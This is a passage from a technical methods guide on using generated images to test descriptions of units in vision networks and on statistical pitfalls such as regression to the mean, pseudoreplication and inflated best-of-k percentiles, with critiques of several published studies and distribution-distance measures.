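| 100 | 0.04 | −0.14 to 0.22 | −0.11 to 0.19 | Equivalent |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.28 | −0.05 to 0.25 | Undecided |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.65 | Different |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Different from zero, but too small to matter |

Choosing Δ is the hard part. When theory doesn't determine it, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect. For tests of descriptions, a fraction of the concept effect is a more natural choice. If polka dots raise a unit's activation by 2.0, a source shift below 0.2 will rarely change the conclusion about the description. The exact fraction is a matter of judgement.

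Narrower limits need more pairs. An 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true shift is zero takes about 8.6/(Δ/s_d)² pairs, or about 171 in the example. CoSy generates 50 images for each description, and 50 pairs are enough only for limits of about 0.41 standard deviations of the differences or wider.

### Testing many units

Testing each unit in a layer of 64 at the 5% level will give about three significant results even if the source affects none of them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) cites a brain-scanning study in which tests not corrected for multiple comparisons found activity in a dead salmon.

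The strictest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of 64 units needs a p-value below 0.0008. For a whole layer, limiting the expected share of false findings is usually more practical. The experimenter sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/64, and reports the k units with the smallest p-values. Equivalence tests on many units also need a correction, but a test of one unit chosen in advance does not.

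Makin and Orban de Xivry also warn against concluding that two effects differ because only one is significant. If SDXL shifts a unit's activation significantly and FLUX doesn't, the experimenter still has to test the difference between the two shifts.

### A study of 793 scene photographs

*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* uses paired tests on hidden units. The researchers trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, to sort photographs from the SUN2012 dataset into ten kinds of scene. They then studied the 64 units in its last dense layer on 793 test photographs. Each unit outputs a single number rather than a spatial map.

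They labelled the units by concept induction, a method from *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024). *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) had already applied it to SUN2012. For each unit, they collected the photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A logic program then searched a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts for one that fitted the objects annotated in the first group but not those in the second. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of web images of the concept activated the unit.

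In the study of generated images, 25 of the 64 units had confirmed labels, such as "bathtub" and "snowy mountain". Some labels fit only loosely. One unit responded to 80% of the web images of skyscrapers but also to 70% of the images of other things.

Each photograph had two generated versions. For the text-guided version, SDXL received the scene label and a list of the annotated objects. For the structure-guided version, Stable Diffusion 1.5 redrew the photograph at a strength of 0.35 and a guidance setting of 12, well above the usual 7.5. In the table below, a unit is strongly active if it reaches at least 80% of its maximum over all the photographs, and a drop is the unit's activation on the photograph minus its activation on the generated image.

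| Result | Text-guided | Structure-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the photograph had more strongly active units, out of pairs that differed | 60% | 68% |
| The same, counting only units with confirmed labels | 65% | 71% |
| Median drop in units whose label matched an object in the photograph | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Median drop in units that were strongly active for the photograph | 2.54 | 2.22 |
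| Strongly active units that stayed so for the generated image | 7% | 20% |
| Units with a lower average on generated images | 42 of 64 | 53 of 64 |

The labelled units had an average activation of about 2.9 on web images of their own concepts, so the median drops of 0.70 and 1.04 are roughly a quarter and a third of that average.

The tests behind the first five rows were all significant, but the p-values for the drops are too small because the tests treated related measurements as independent. The comparison by label used 890 and 885 combinations of a unit and a photograph, although there were only 793 photographs. Five units had labels that included "skyscraper", so one photograph of a skyscraper could count up to five times. Lazic (2010) describes this error in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* and found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*.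 The experimenter can avoid it by averaging the units within each photograph before testing, or by resampling whole photographs in the bootstrap.

### Replications and degraded photographs

The researchers repeated the study with a different network, ResNet50V2, and 1,370 photographs from the scene dataset ADE20K. They generated one set of partners with Stable Diffusion models and another with FLUX.1. As a control, they compared the SUN2012 photographs with compressed and blurred copies. The table gives the median drop for units selected by label and for units selected because the photograph activated them strongly.

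| Images compared with the photographs | Selected by label | Selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| SUN2012, text-guided | 0.70 | 2.54 |
| SUN2012, structure-guided | 1.04 | 2.22 |
| ADE20K, text-guided, Stable Diffusion | 1.47 | 4.28 |
| ADE20K, structure-guided, Stable Diffusion | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| ADE20K, text-guided, FLUX | 1.12 | 3.30 |
| ADE20K, structure-guided, FLUX | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| SUN2012, JPEG copies at quality 70 | −0.04 | 0.33 |
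| SUN2012, mildly blurred copies | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| SUN2012, moderately blurred copies | 0.17 | 0.74 |

With text-guided images, the drop for units selected by label is large in all three settings. With structure-guided images, it nearly disappears on ADE20K. The rank-biserial correlations, which don't depend on the scale of each network's activations, show the same pattern. For structure-guided images, they were 0.66 on SUN2012 and only 0.19 and 0.21 on ADE20K, close to the 0.21 for moderate blur. The researchers noticed visible distortions in their structure-guided images, especially when the original photograph had a low resolution, which may explain much of the larger drop on SUN2012.

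The median drop for Stable Diffusion on ADE20K was small, but the mean drop was 0.41, four times the median, so activations must have dropped much more in some pairs than in the rest. A scatter plot would show whether those pairs contain the distorted images.

The controls make simple compression an unlikely explanation. JPEG copies slightly raised the activations of units selected by label, with a 95% interval for the change of 0.02 to 0.12. This result was non-significant because the one-sided test could detect only a drop. Moderate blur significantly lowered activations in every comparison, so a loss of fine detail remains a possible cause.

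### Regression to the mean

In every row of the table, the drop is larger when the researchers selected units by their activation on the photograph. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the source had no effect. When two measurements correlate imperfectly, cases with an extreme value on one tend to be less extreme on the other. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high midterm marks, who on average do less well in the final exam even though they have not become less able.

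Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, gives the formula. If z is the number of standard deviations from the mean, then the expected value for the partner is

$$z_{\text{generated}}=\rho\,z_{\text{photograph}}$$

Suppose activations correlate at 0.6 within pairs and have the same mean and spread for generated images and photographs. Photographs 3 standard deviations above the mean will then have generated partners that average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above it. Activations appear to drop by 1.2 standard deviations, although there is no source effect.

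The same happens if the experimenter selects the generated images instead. If they pick generated images 3 standard deviations above the mean, the paired photographs will average 1.8, and photographs will appear to weaken the unit's response. Shanks simulated 200 people with two scores that correlated at 0.28. The quarter with the highest scores on one measure averaged 1.22 standard deviations above the mean on that measure but only 0.33 on the other, almost exactly as the formula predicts. Unit activations are often skewed, with many zeros, so the formula is only approximate for them.

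Activations can correlate imperfectly even when both images in each pair are real photographs. A unit for "desk" may respond strongly to one photograph because the desk is large, well lit and seen from a good angle. Another photograph of an office with a desk will usually lack that combination, and so will an image generated from the words "office" and "desk".

The JPEG copies provide the clearest evidence that selection matters. They caused no drop in units selected by label, but a median drop of 0.33 in units selected by activation. The extra drop grows as the paired images match less closely. On SUN2012, selecting by activation adds about 0.4 for JPEG copies, 0.5 for mild blur, 0.6 for moderate blur, 1.2 for structure-guided images and 1.8 for text-guided ones. Regression to the mean would produce this order. Some of the extra drop could still be real. For instance, if generated images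 weaken every activation by the same percentage, strong activations would lose the most. The two causes can't be separated using the published figures.

### A count that can only fall

The study's third hypothesis was that generated images activate fewer of the units that are strongly active for the paired photographs. For each photograph, the researchers listed the strongly active units and counted how many stayed strongly active for the generated image. They didn't count units that were strongly active only for the generated image, so its count could equal the photograph's but never exceed it.

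As a result, the photograph had the higher activation in 100% of the pairs that differed, and the rank-biserial correlation was 1. JPEG copies and blurred copies gave the same scores. These results could not have turned out otherwise, so the p-values, which were as low as 10⁻⁵³, are uninformative.

The share of units that stayed strongly active is more informative. On SUN2012, it was 7% for text-guided images, 20% for structure-guided ones, and 60% for JPEG copies. On ADE20K, it was about 3% to 5% for text-guided images and 45% for structure-guided ones. Text-guided images don't reproduce most of a photograph's strongest activations. But without the share for a second photograph with the same objects, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the generator.

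### Which results survive

The drop is most convincing for units selected by label, because the researchers chose these units by the objects in the photograph. However, they apparently derived the labels from the same 793 photographs that they later compared with generated images, so a photograph that activated a unit strongly by chance could have influenced its label. The JPEG control can't rule this out, because the copies are so similar to the originals that regression to the mean would barely affect them. But the labels also had to work on web images, so the bias is probably small.

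The analysis could even understate the drop, because it excluded cases in which either image left the unit at zero. It kept 966 combinations for JPEG copies but only 890 and 885 for generated images. The photographs were the same, so in at least 76 and 81 cases the photograph activated the unit and the generated image left it at zero. But the filter also removed an unknown number of cases in which only the generated image activated the unit.

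The cause of the drop is less clear. A list of objects doesn't specify their size or position, and the researchers report no check that the objects appeared. The published prompt also uses the word "interior" for every scene, although five of the ten classes, including highways and snowy mountains, are outdoors. The drop for text-guided images may therefore come largely from missing or smaller objects. The structure-guided images keep the layout, so they are better evidence about the effect of the source itself, and their drop on ADE20K was small.

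The counts of units with lower averages use every pair, so regression to the mean can't explain them. On SUN2012, 42 and 53 of the 64 units had lower averages. On ADE20K, the counts were close to half, at 38 and 37 with Stable Diffusion and 34 and 31 with FLUX. The counts also include units that barely changed, such as one whose average fell by 0.00007. There were no tests for individual units and no correction for testing many of them.

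The 64 units cannot be treated as independent. JPEG compression lowered the averages of only 12, far fewer than expected if each unit had an independent 50% chance of falling. Many units' averages probably changed together, and any unit that never activates counts as not lower. Still, 53 units had lower averages on SUN2012, far more than the 12 under compression, so the structure-guided images did change that network's responses, though their visible distortions may be the reason.

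### Selecting pairs without creating a drop

The simplest remedy is to select photographs by annotation, so that every photograph in which annotators marked a desk enters the comparison, whatever the unit's activation. If the labels come from activations, the experimenter should derive them from half of the photographs and test them on the other half. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend this kind of split for neurons grouped by their initial activity, because even when the data are pure noise, the quiet neurons seem to become more active and the active ones quieter.

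If strong activations are the point of interest, the experimenter can select from both sides. Let δ be the true source shift and suppose both kinds of image have a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$D_{\text{photo}}=(1-\rho)z-\delta,\qquad D_{\text{gen}}=(1-\rho)z+\delta,\qquad \delta=\frac{D_{\text{gen}}-D_{\text{photo}}}{2}$$

D_photo is the drop in activation from selected photographs to their generated partners, and D_gen is the drop from selected generated images to their photographs. With ρ = 0.6, z = 3 and a true shift of −0.3, D_photo is 1.5 and D_gen is 0.9, so (D_gen − D_photo)/2 recovers the true shift. Selecting only photographs and treating D_photo as the source effect would overstate its size fivefold.

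Real-to-real pairs require fewer assumptions. For each selected photograph, the experimenter finds a second photograph of the same kind of scene with similar objects. If the unit's mean activation is 3.0 on the selected photographs, 1.8 on the second photographs and 1.5 on the generated images, the source effect is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3. The second photograph should resemble the first about as closely as the generated image does. This is feasible for text-guided pairs, but a regenerated image copies the original's layout so closely that only neighbouring video frames or repeated shots of the same scene would be a fair comparison.

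It also helps to keep the whole range of activations. *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments* recommends this for gene measurements, where retesting only the top-ranked genes gave less accurate results. In psychology, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* that researchers should stop selecting trials by their measured values and study how two measures change together across a range of conditions. The graded series of regenerated images allows this kind of analysis for units.

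Selection can also exaggerate activations on generated images. LINE's search keeps the phrase with the highest mean activation over five generated images. That mean is partly high by chance, so it will usually be lower for new images of the same phrase. An experimenter could mistake this drop for a difference between generated images and photographs.

### Why CoSy found slightly higher activations

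Kopf and colleagues found the opposite when they checked CoSy, with slightly higher activations on generated images than on photographs. Regression to the mean can't fully explain the conflict, because hidden units selected by label also had lower activations on generated images. The two studies differ in several other ways.

Object size is probably an important factor. CoSy's close-ups enlarge a single object, while the scene study's prompts list many objects, each of which may be small, partly hidden or missing. The generator could therefore raise activations in one study and lower them in the other, even if units don't generally respond more strongly to real or generated images. On ADE20K, activations drop only slightly for structure-guided images, which fits this explanation because those images keep objects at about their original size.

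CoSy's check also differed from the scene study in using output units rather than hidden ones. ImageNet classifiers learn from more than a million photographs, whereas the InceptionV3 scene network had only about 3,000 for fine-tuning and validation. Its hidden units may depend more on how those particular photographs look, though neither study tested this.

Finally, the scene study used one-sided tests that looked only for drops in activation, and it lists the size of the change only for units whose average fell. On SUN2012 with text-guided images, the average didn't fall for 22 of the 64 units. Without knowing how much those averages rose, we can't tell whether the layer as a whole became less active.

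One experiment could separate most of these explanations. The experimenter would record hidden and output units in a single ImageNet classifier on photographs, on close-ups generated from class names, and on images generated from full captions with object sizes matched to the photographs. If the prompt is responsible, both kinds of unit should respond more to the close-ups than to the photographs, and about equally to the photographs and the size-matched images. If the layer is responsible, the hidden units should respond less to the generated images than to the photographs with either prompt.

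## Checking that generated images stay within the network's natural range

Paired images show how much a unit's activation changes with the image source, but not whether photographs ever produce activations like those on the generated images. If they don't, the test describes the unit under conditions that never occur in normal use. An experimenter can check this by comparing the unit's activations on generated images with its activations on a large set of photographs. The experimenter can also compare activations across the whole layer, because a unit can have an ordinary activation even when photographs never produce the layer's overall combination of activations.

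### Activations as percentiles of photographs

The percentile of a generated image x is the share of n reference photographs that activate the unit less, with ties counting half:

$$P(x)=\frac{100}{n}\left(\#\{i:a_i<a(x)\}+\tfrac12\,\#\{i:a_i=a(x)\}\right)$$

The reference set has to be large because the interesting values lie in the tail. Only ten of 1,000 photographs lie above the 99th percentile, compared with 500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs.

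The mean percentile of the concept images, divided by 100, equals CoSy's AUC, apart from ties. The individual percentiles also show how much the images differ. An AUC of 0.90 can mean that all 50 images are at the 90th percentile, or that 40 are at the top and ten are at the median. In the second case, the experimenter should look at the ten images at the median, since the generator may have failed to draw the concept in them.

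It helps to calculate the percentile of each generated image's activation twice, once among all photographs and once among photographs of the described concept. An image at the 99.5th percentile of all photographs and the 60th percentile of polka-dot photographs activates the unit strongly, but within the range of real polka dots. If it activates the unit more than every polka-dot photograph does, the cause may be a close-up view, an unusually clean pattern or an artifact of the generator.

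Percentiles can mislead for sparse units. If a unit is at zero for 97% of photographs, any positive activation is above the 97th percentile. The experimenter should therefore also report the raw activations and the share of exact zeros in each set. If 30% of polka-dot photographs leave the unit at zero but only 2% of generated ones do, the generated images are easier examples. The experimenter should also compare the spread of activations, since a narrow band for the generated images suggests that they are all variations of one picture.

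Some generated images may exceed the highest photograph's activation by chance. If 50 concept photographs and 50 generated images came from the same distribution of activations, the highest of the 100 would be a generated image half the time. Five or more generated images would exceed every photograph only 2.8% of the time, so a result like that would be a warning that the generated images may be outside the natural range.

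Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed why activations above the natural maximum deserve suspicion. They studied feature visualizations, images optimized from noise to activate a unit as strongly as possible, which usually activate it far more than photographs do. They modified each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50 by adding a component that was inactive on photographs and switched on only above the natural maximum. The visualizations of all 512 units became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy on photographs didn't change. So a unit's behaviour above its natural range can be unrelated to its behaviour within it.

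### A percentile test on models of monkey neurons

*Letting the neural code speak* applies percentiles to 438 neurons from macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 from V4, a later area. The researchers predicted each neuron's response to the generated images with a "digital twin", a network trained on the neuron's recorded responses to photographs, rather than showing the images to the monkeys. They kept only neurons whose predictions correlated with the recordings at more than 0.4, which excluded almost half of the recorded V4 neurons.

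The twin of a V4 neuron is a weighted combination of features from a fixed ResNet-50, so it is similar to a unit in a vision network. This makes the study more relevant to tests on vision networks than its focus on neurons suggests. Its evidence about the neurons themselves is indirect, because a twin fitted to photographs may not predict their responses to generated images well.

For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twin. A language model then wrote a description from captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses, and turned it into 15 prompts. The generator Imagen 4 drew one image per prompt. The researchers searched for the best rotation, position and scale of each image, then recorded whether the best image passed a percentile of the ImageNet responses. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, they did the same with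 the 15 images with the lowest predicted responses and the lower tail.

In V4, 96.1% of neurons passed the 95th percentile, compared with 8.8% in the control. The control used ImageNet photographs, so it can't show how many neurons would have passed with generated images of something unrelated.

### The effect of reporting the best image

Picking the best image makes a high percentile much easier to reach. If each of k independent images has a probability p of passing, the best one passes with probability

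$$1-(1-p)^k$$

By definition, a random photograph has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. With 15 photographs, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. With 50 photographs, it is 92%. Searching over rotations and positions raises these chances, since every variant is another opportunity to exceed the threshold.

The last column of the table gives the chance for the best of 15 random photographs without such a search. The other figures are the shares of neurons that passed in the study.

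| Area and direction | Threshold | Best generated image | Study's control | Best of 15 random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.8% | 54% |
| V4, activation | Above 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% | 14% |
| V1, activation | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% | 54% |
| V1, activation | Above 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% | 14% |
| V4, suppression | Below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% | 54% |
| V4, suppression | Below 1st | 78.9% | 0.0% | 14% |
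| V1, suppression | Below 10th | 59.5% | 43.8% | 79% |
| V1, suppression | Below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% | 54% |
| V1, suppression | Below 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% | 14% |

The paper doesn't state how many photographs the control used for each neuron, but the control's rates are far too low for it to have used the best of 15. A fair control would have done so and passed the 95th percentile for at least 54% of neurons, so the gap between 96.1% and 8.8% exaggerates how much the descriptions contributed.

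The V4 result is still well supported. At the 99th percentile, 84.4% is far above 14%, even allowing for a sizeable boost from the search. Images from the same generator also drove V4 responses into either the upper or the lower tail, depending on the prompt. A source effect that shifts responses to all generated images in one direction couldn't produce both results.

Suppression in V1 is much weaker. The generated images drove 56.6% of neurons below the 5th percentile, which is about what 15 random photographs would achieve. At the 10th percentile, they did worse than random photographs would. The descriptions seem to work very well for roughly half of the neurons, which fell below the 1st percentile, and not at all for most of the rest.

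The researchers suggest that exact orientations and fine patterns are hard to describe in words, or that one description covers only some of the things that suppress a neuron. The 15 images for a neuron may also be so alike that they all fail together, or generated images may raise V1 responses whatever they show. The second effect would make activation easier and suppression harder, which is the pattern in the table. Measuring responses to unrelated images from the same generator would test for it.

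Passing the 95th percentile is also a modest achievement, because 60,000 of the 1.2 million reference images lie above it. The researchers acknowledge that reaching the top 5% is a weaker result than matching the 15 strongest images.

An experimenter can avoid the inflation by reporting the median percentile, or the share of all images above a threshold. If only the best of 15 images matters, the threshold should rise to the 99.66th percentile, which keeps the chance that at least one of 15 random photographs exceeds it at 5%. No simple formula works for a spatial search because the variants of an image are not independent, so the control has to go through the same search, with the same number of images and the same rule for picking the best.

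### Four ways to measure distance in a layer

Percentiles are computed for one unit at a time, so they can miss unusual combinations of activations. Suppose units A and B have a correlation of 0.9 across photographs, and a generated image puts A one standard deviation above its mean and B one below. Both values are ordinary, but the combination is very rare. A later unit that computes A minus B would be about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean.

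To detect such combinations, the experimenter records the activations of all d units in the tested layer as one vector per image. The vectors have mean μ_R and covariance matrix Σ_R for photographs, and mean μ_G and covariance matrix Σ_G for generated images. A covariance matrix contains each unit's variance and shows which units vary together.

**Fréchet distance.** This treats both sets as multivariate bell curves and compares their means and covariances:

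$$F=\lVert\mu_R-\mu_G\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_G-2\left(\Sigma_R^{1/2}\Sigma_G\Sigma_R^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

The Fréchet distance between features of an Inception classifier is the standard score for image generators. It is a poor choice for tests with few images because, as *MIND* (2026) points out, the estimated covariance matrix lacks full rank unless there are more images than units. The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so a test on that layer would need more than 2,048 images.

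Even with more images than units, the usual estimate of the Fréchet Inception Distance can be too high. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that the excess can be proportional to d²/n, where d is the number of units and n is the number of images. For 2,048 independent units with a variance of 1, the excess is about d²/4n. With 50,000 images and an exactly known reference distribution, the expected estimate is about 21 when the true distance is zero. Shifting the means of 21 units by one standard deviation would give the same distance.

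Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias also depends on the generator, so one generator can look closer to photographs than another only because its bias is smaller. They proposed extrapolating to an infinite number of images. In the simplest version, which Chen and colleagues describe, the experimenter splits the images into a third and two thirds, doubles the estimate from the larger part and subtracts the estimate from the smaller. This cancels the largest term of the bias. Some bias remains, since *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no unbiased estimator of this distance exists.

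The Fréchet distance can also be zero for different distributions. *FLD+* (2024) gives the example of a single bell curve and a mixture of four that has the same overall mean and covariance as the single curve.

**Maximum mean discrepancy.** This avoids the assumption of bell curves by comparing images pair by pair. A kernel k(u, v) measures how similar two vectors are, for example exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For photographs r and generated images g, the estimate, which *AtteConDA* (2026) writes out for image embeddings, is

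$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(r_i,r_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(g_i,g_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(r_i,g_j)$$

The unbiased estimate of squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarity within each set of images and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the distributions match, the result scatters around zero and is sometimes negative. *M3-Score* (2026) describes the version on CLIP features as unbiased and able to work with few images, which makes it a better default for a few hundred images. To get a p-value, the experimenter shuffles the labels "photograph" and "generated" many times and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the original. The result depends on the kernel width σ, so the experimenter should fix it in advance or report results for several values.

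**Mahalanobis distance.** This gives a value for each image. It measures how far the image's vector h is from the average photograph, relative to how much photographs vary in that direction:

$$D^2(h)=(h-\mu_R)^{\top}\,\Sigma_R^{-1}\,(h-\mu_R)$$

If the vectors of photographs follow a bell curve, D² averages about d for the photographs, so a value near 2,000 is normal in a layer of 2,048 units. The calculation needs more photographs than units, and the baseline must come from photographs not used to estimate the mean and covariance. With 4,096 photographs and 2,048 units, new photographs have about twice the average D² of the ones used for fitting, so comparing generated images with the fitted photographs would seem to show a large shift even if there were none. With 50,000 photographs, the difference is only about 4%.

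Reducing the layer to its main directions of variation makes the covariance easier to estimate. But it may discard directions in which photographs hardly vary, where a generator's trace would be easiest to detect.

In a **classifier two-sample test**, the experimenter trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and measures its accuracy on held-out images. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) shows that if the sets don't differ, the accuracy on t held-out images approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4t). With 100 held-out images, an accuracy above about 58% is significant at the 5% level. The paper's power formula implies that about 150 held-out images give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that lets the classifier reach 60% accuracy.

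The result is easy to understand, and a linear classifier's weights show the direction that separates the sets. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the training images can't be used for the test, so the method works poorly with small samples. If the images come in matched pairs, both images in a pair must go in the same set, training or test. Otherwise, the classifier may give a held-out image the opposite label, that of its nearly identical partner in the training set, and the accuracy will be too low.

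| Measure | Result | Images needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | One number per pair of sets | More than d in each set; up to the order of d² to make the bias small | Sees only means and covariances |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | One number per pair of sets | No minimum tied to d; a few hundred is a reasonable start | Depends on the kernel |
| Mahalanobis distance | One number per image | Many more photographs than d | Treats all photographs as one bell curve |
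| Classifier two-sample test | Accuracy | About 150 held-out images for a 60% accuracy, plus training images | Misses differences that the classifier can't learn |

### A baseline from photographs

These numbers are hard to interpret without the same measurements between sets of photographs. The distance between two random halves of one photograph collection shows how large it can be by chance. Each half should contain as many images as each set in the real comparison. The distance between that collection and a second one, from other cameras and websites, shows how large it can be when photographs come from a different source. If generated polka dots are no further from ImageNet's polka dots than the second collection's are, the network probably has no special difficulty with them.

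All the image sets need the same content and file handling. *TRIG* (2026) cites earlier work showing that resizing and compression alone change the features and therefore the Fréchet score.

Like CLIP similarity, these distances depend on the network used to compute them, so they should be computed from the tested network's features. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to compare edited images with real photographs of adverse conditions. In CLIP's features, images edited by OpenAI's model were closer to the photographs than those edited by Qwen (46.5 against 53.7), but in the features of DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without text, Qwen's were closer (85.4 against 96.8).

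### Why a distance can't settle the matter

A layer distance measures differences between representations in every direction, but a unit may respond to only one direction. Suppose a layer has two independent features, h₁ and h₂, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the tested unit's activation equals h₁. Generator A adds 3 to h₂ on every image, and generator B adds 0.5 to h₁.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
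|---|---|---|
| Shift in (h₁, h₂) | (0, 3) | (0.5, 0) |
| Fréchet distance | 9 | 0.25 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, squared, with σ = 1 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Mahalanobis distance between the means | 3 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 93% | 60% |
| Shift in the unit's activation | 0 | 0.5 |

A is much further from photographs than B on all four measures, but only B changes the unit's activation. If polka dots raise the activation by 1.0, B's shift is half as large as that effect. For a unit that depends on h₂ instead, only A would change the activation.

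The Mahalanobis distance does provide a limit. Let Δ be the difference between the two means, and let a unit compute a weighted sum of the layer's features with weights w. Then

$$\frac{|w^{\top}\Delta|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_R\,w}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_R^{-1}\Delta}$$

For any unit that combines a layer's features linearly, the mean shift in standard deviations is at most the Mahalanobis distance between the layer's mean features on natural and generated images. If that distance is 0.1, no such unit can shift by more than 0.1 standard deviations on average. This bound is useful for checking a whole layer, but it doesn't cover units in later layers that combine features nonlinearly.

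A large distance is much less informative. With 2,048 features and a distance of 10, a good classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly. But if the shift has no particular relation to what the units respond to, a typical unit would shift by only about 10/√2048, or 0.22 standard deviations. The mean shift within pairs measures the effect on a given unit directly, so it should count for more than any layer distance.

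### Comparing processing paths

A layer distance says little about whether a generated dalmatian and a photographed one activate the same units on the way through the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for feature visualizations of the output units of Inception-V1. For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations from a visualization and those from photographs of the same class. They then rescaled it:

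$$s=\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here ρ_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and ρ_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means a visualization of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

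The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The visualizations therefore activated the right output units by a largely different route, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations don't explain how the network processes photographs. They argue that different low-level features alone would be acceptable, but the mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects.

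They also built an extreme case by hand, a circuit of six units that responded to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization showed a doughnut. One unit was a small classifier that distinguished photographs from visualizations with 99.49% accuracy and switched the circuit between the two behaviours. When the researchers used such circuits for every output unit, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

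The method can be applied directly to diffusion images, but they would probably score higher than feature visualizations. An optimizer shapes a feature visualization to exploit the tested network, whereas a diffusion model generates an image from a prompt without access to that network, so the result looks much more like a photograph. The paper's mathematical proofs concern how little the most activating image reveals about a function, so they don't apply to a varied set of images generated from a description. LINE's search is closer to feature visualization, because it keeps the phrases whose images activate the unit most.

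The experimenter runs the check on generated images of the concept instead of visualizations. If the correlations are 0.40 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes and 0.35 between generated images and photographs, the score is 0.75. Scores above 1 are possible when the generated images show a very typical example, which resembles most photographs more than they resemble each other. A score near 0 in the layers just before the unit would be a strong reason to distrust the test. A high score is only weak reassurance because a small difference may still matter to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues likewise call their check necessary but not sufficient.

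The hand-built circuit is still a reason for caution when testing with diffusion images. It needs only a signal that separates generated images from natural ones, and many vision networks have one for diffusion images.

### How well vision networks separate generated images

The usual test freezes a trained network and fits a linear classifier to its features. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) trained such classifiers on photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, then tested them on four collections from social media and online forums. The classifiers averaged 94.0% accuracy with DINOv3's features but 63.6% with those of its predecessor, DINOv2.

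The lower figure shouldn't reassure anyone testing units in DINOv2, because that network's classifier reached 96.7% on new images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself. Detection researchers care about unfamiliar generators, but a unit test uses a known one, so what matters here is whether the network separates that generator's images from photographs.

Training data seems to explain much of the difference between networks. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of DINOv3 with the same architecture, one trained on web images and one on satellite images. On one collection, the classifier recognized 89.5% of generated images with the web version and 12.1% with the satellite version. But the satellite version still averaged 70.6% on a standard benchmark, well above chance, so their conclusion that the ability depends entirely on having seen generated images in training is too strong. The satellite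 version had also seen no ordinary photographs, which could have weakened its features in other ways. ImageNet's photographs predate diffusion models, so a classifier trained on them has probably not learned a concept of a generated image, but its texture features may still respond differently to generated images.

The same linear classifiers flagged only 0.4% to 17% of photographs that had passed through an autoencoder. The direction that marks fully generated images in these networks therefore depends little on autoencoder traces. The features may still contain such traces, since none of the classifiers was trained on reconstructions. A DINOv2-based detector that was trained on reconstructions caught 68% to nearly 100% of them.

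*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that detection results now favour purely visual encoders such as DINOv3 over encoders trained with text. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, which was trained on images and captions. They projected each encoder's features onto the direction that best separated photographs from generated images. The two distributions overlapped by 9.0% for DINOv3 and only 1.1% for Perception Encoder, yet an ordinary linear classifier was less accurate on new collections when it used Perception Encoder's features (84.8%) than when it used DINOv3's (94.3%). A classifier can therefore fail to tell photographs from generated images because it learned the wrong direction, even when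 the features contain a good one.

Perception Encoder also classified images as generated or real without additional training, based on whether it placed each image closer to the text "AI generated" or "a real photo". It was right 86.5% of the time. Some networks therefore represent an image's source as a separate concept, which a unit could respond to like any other.

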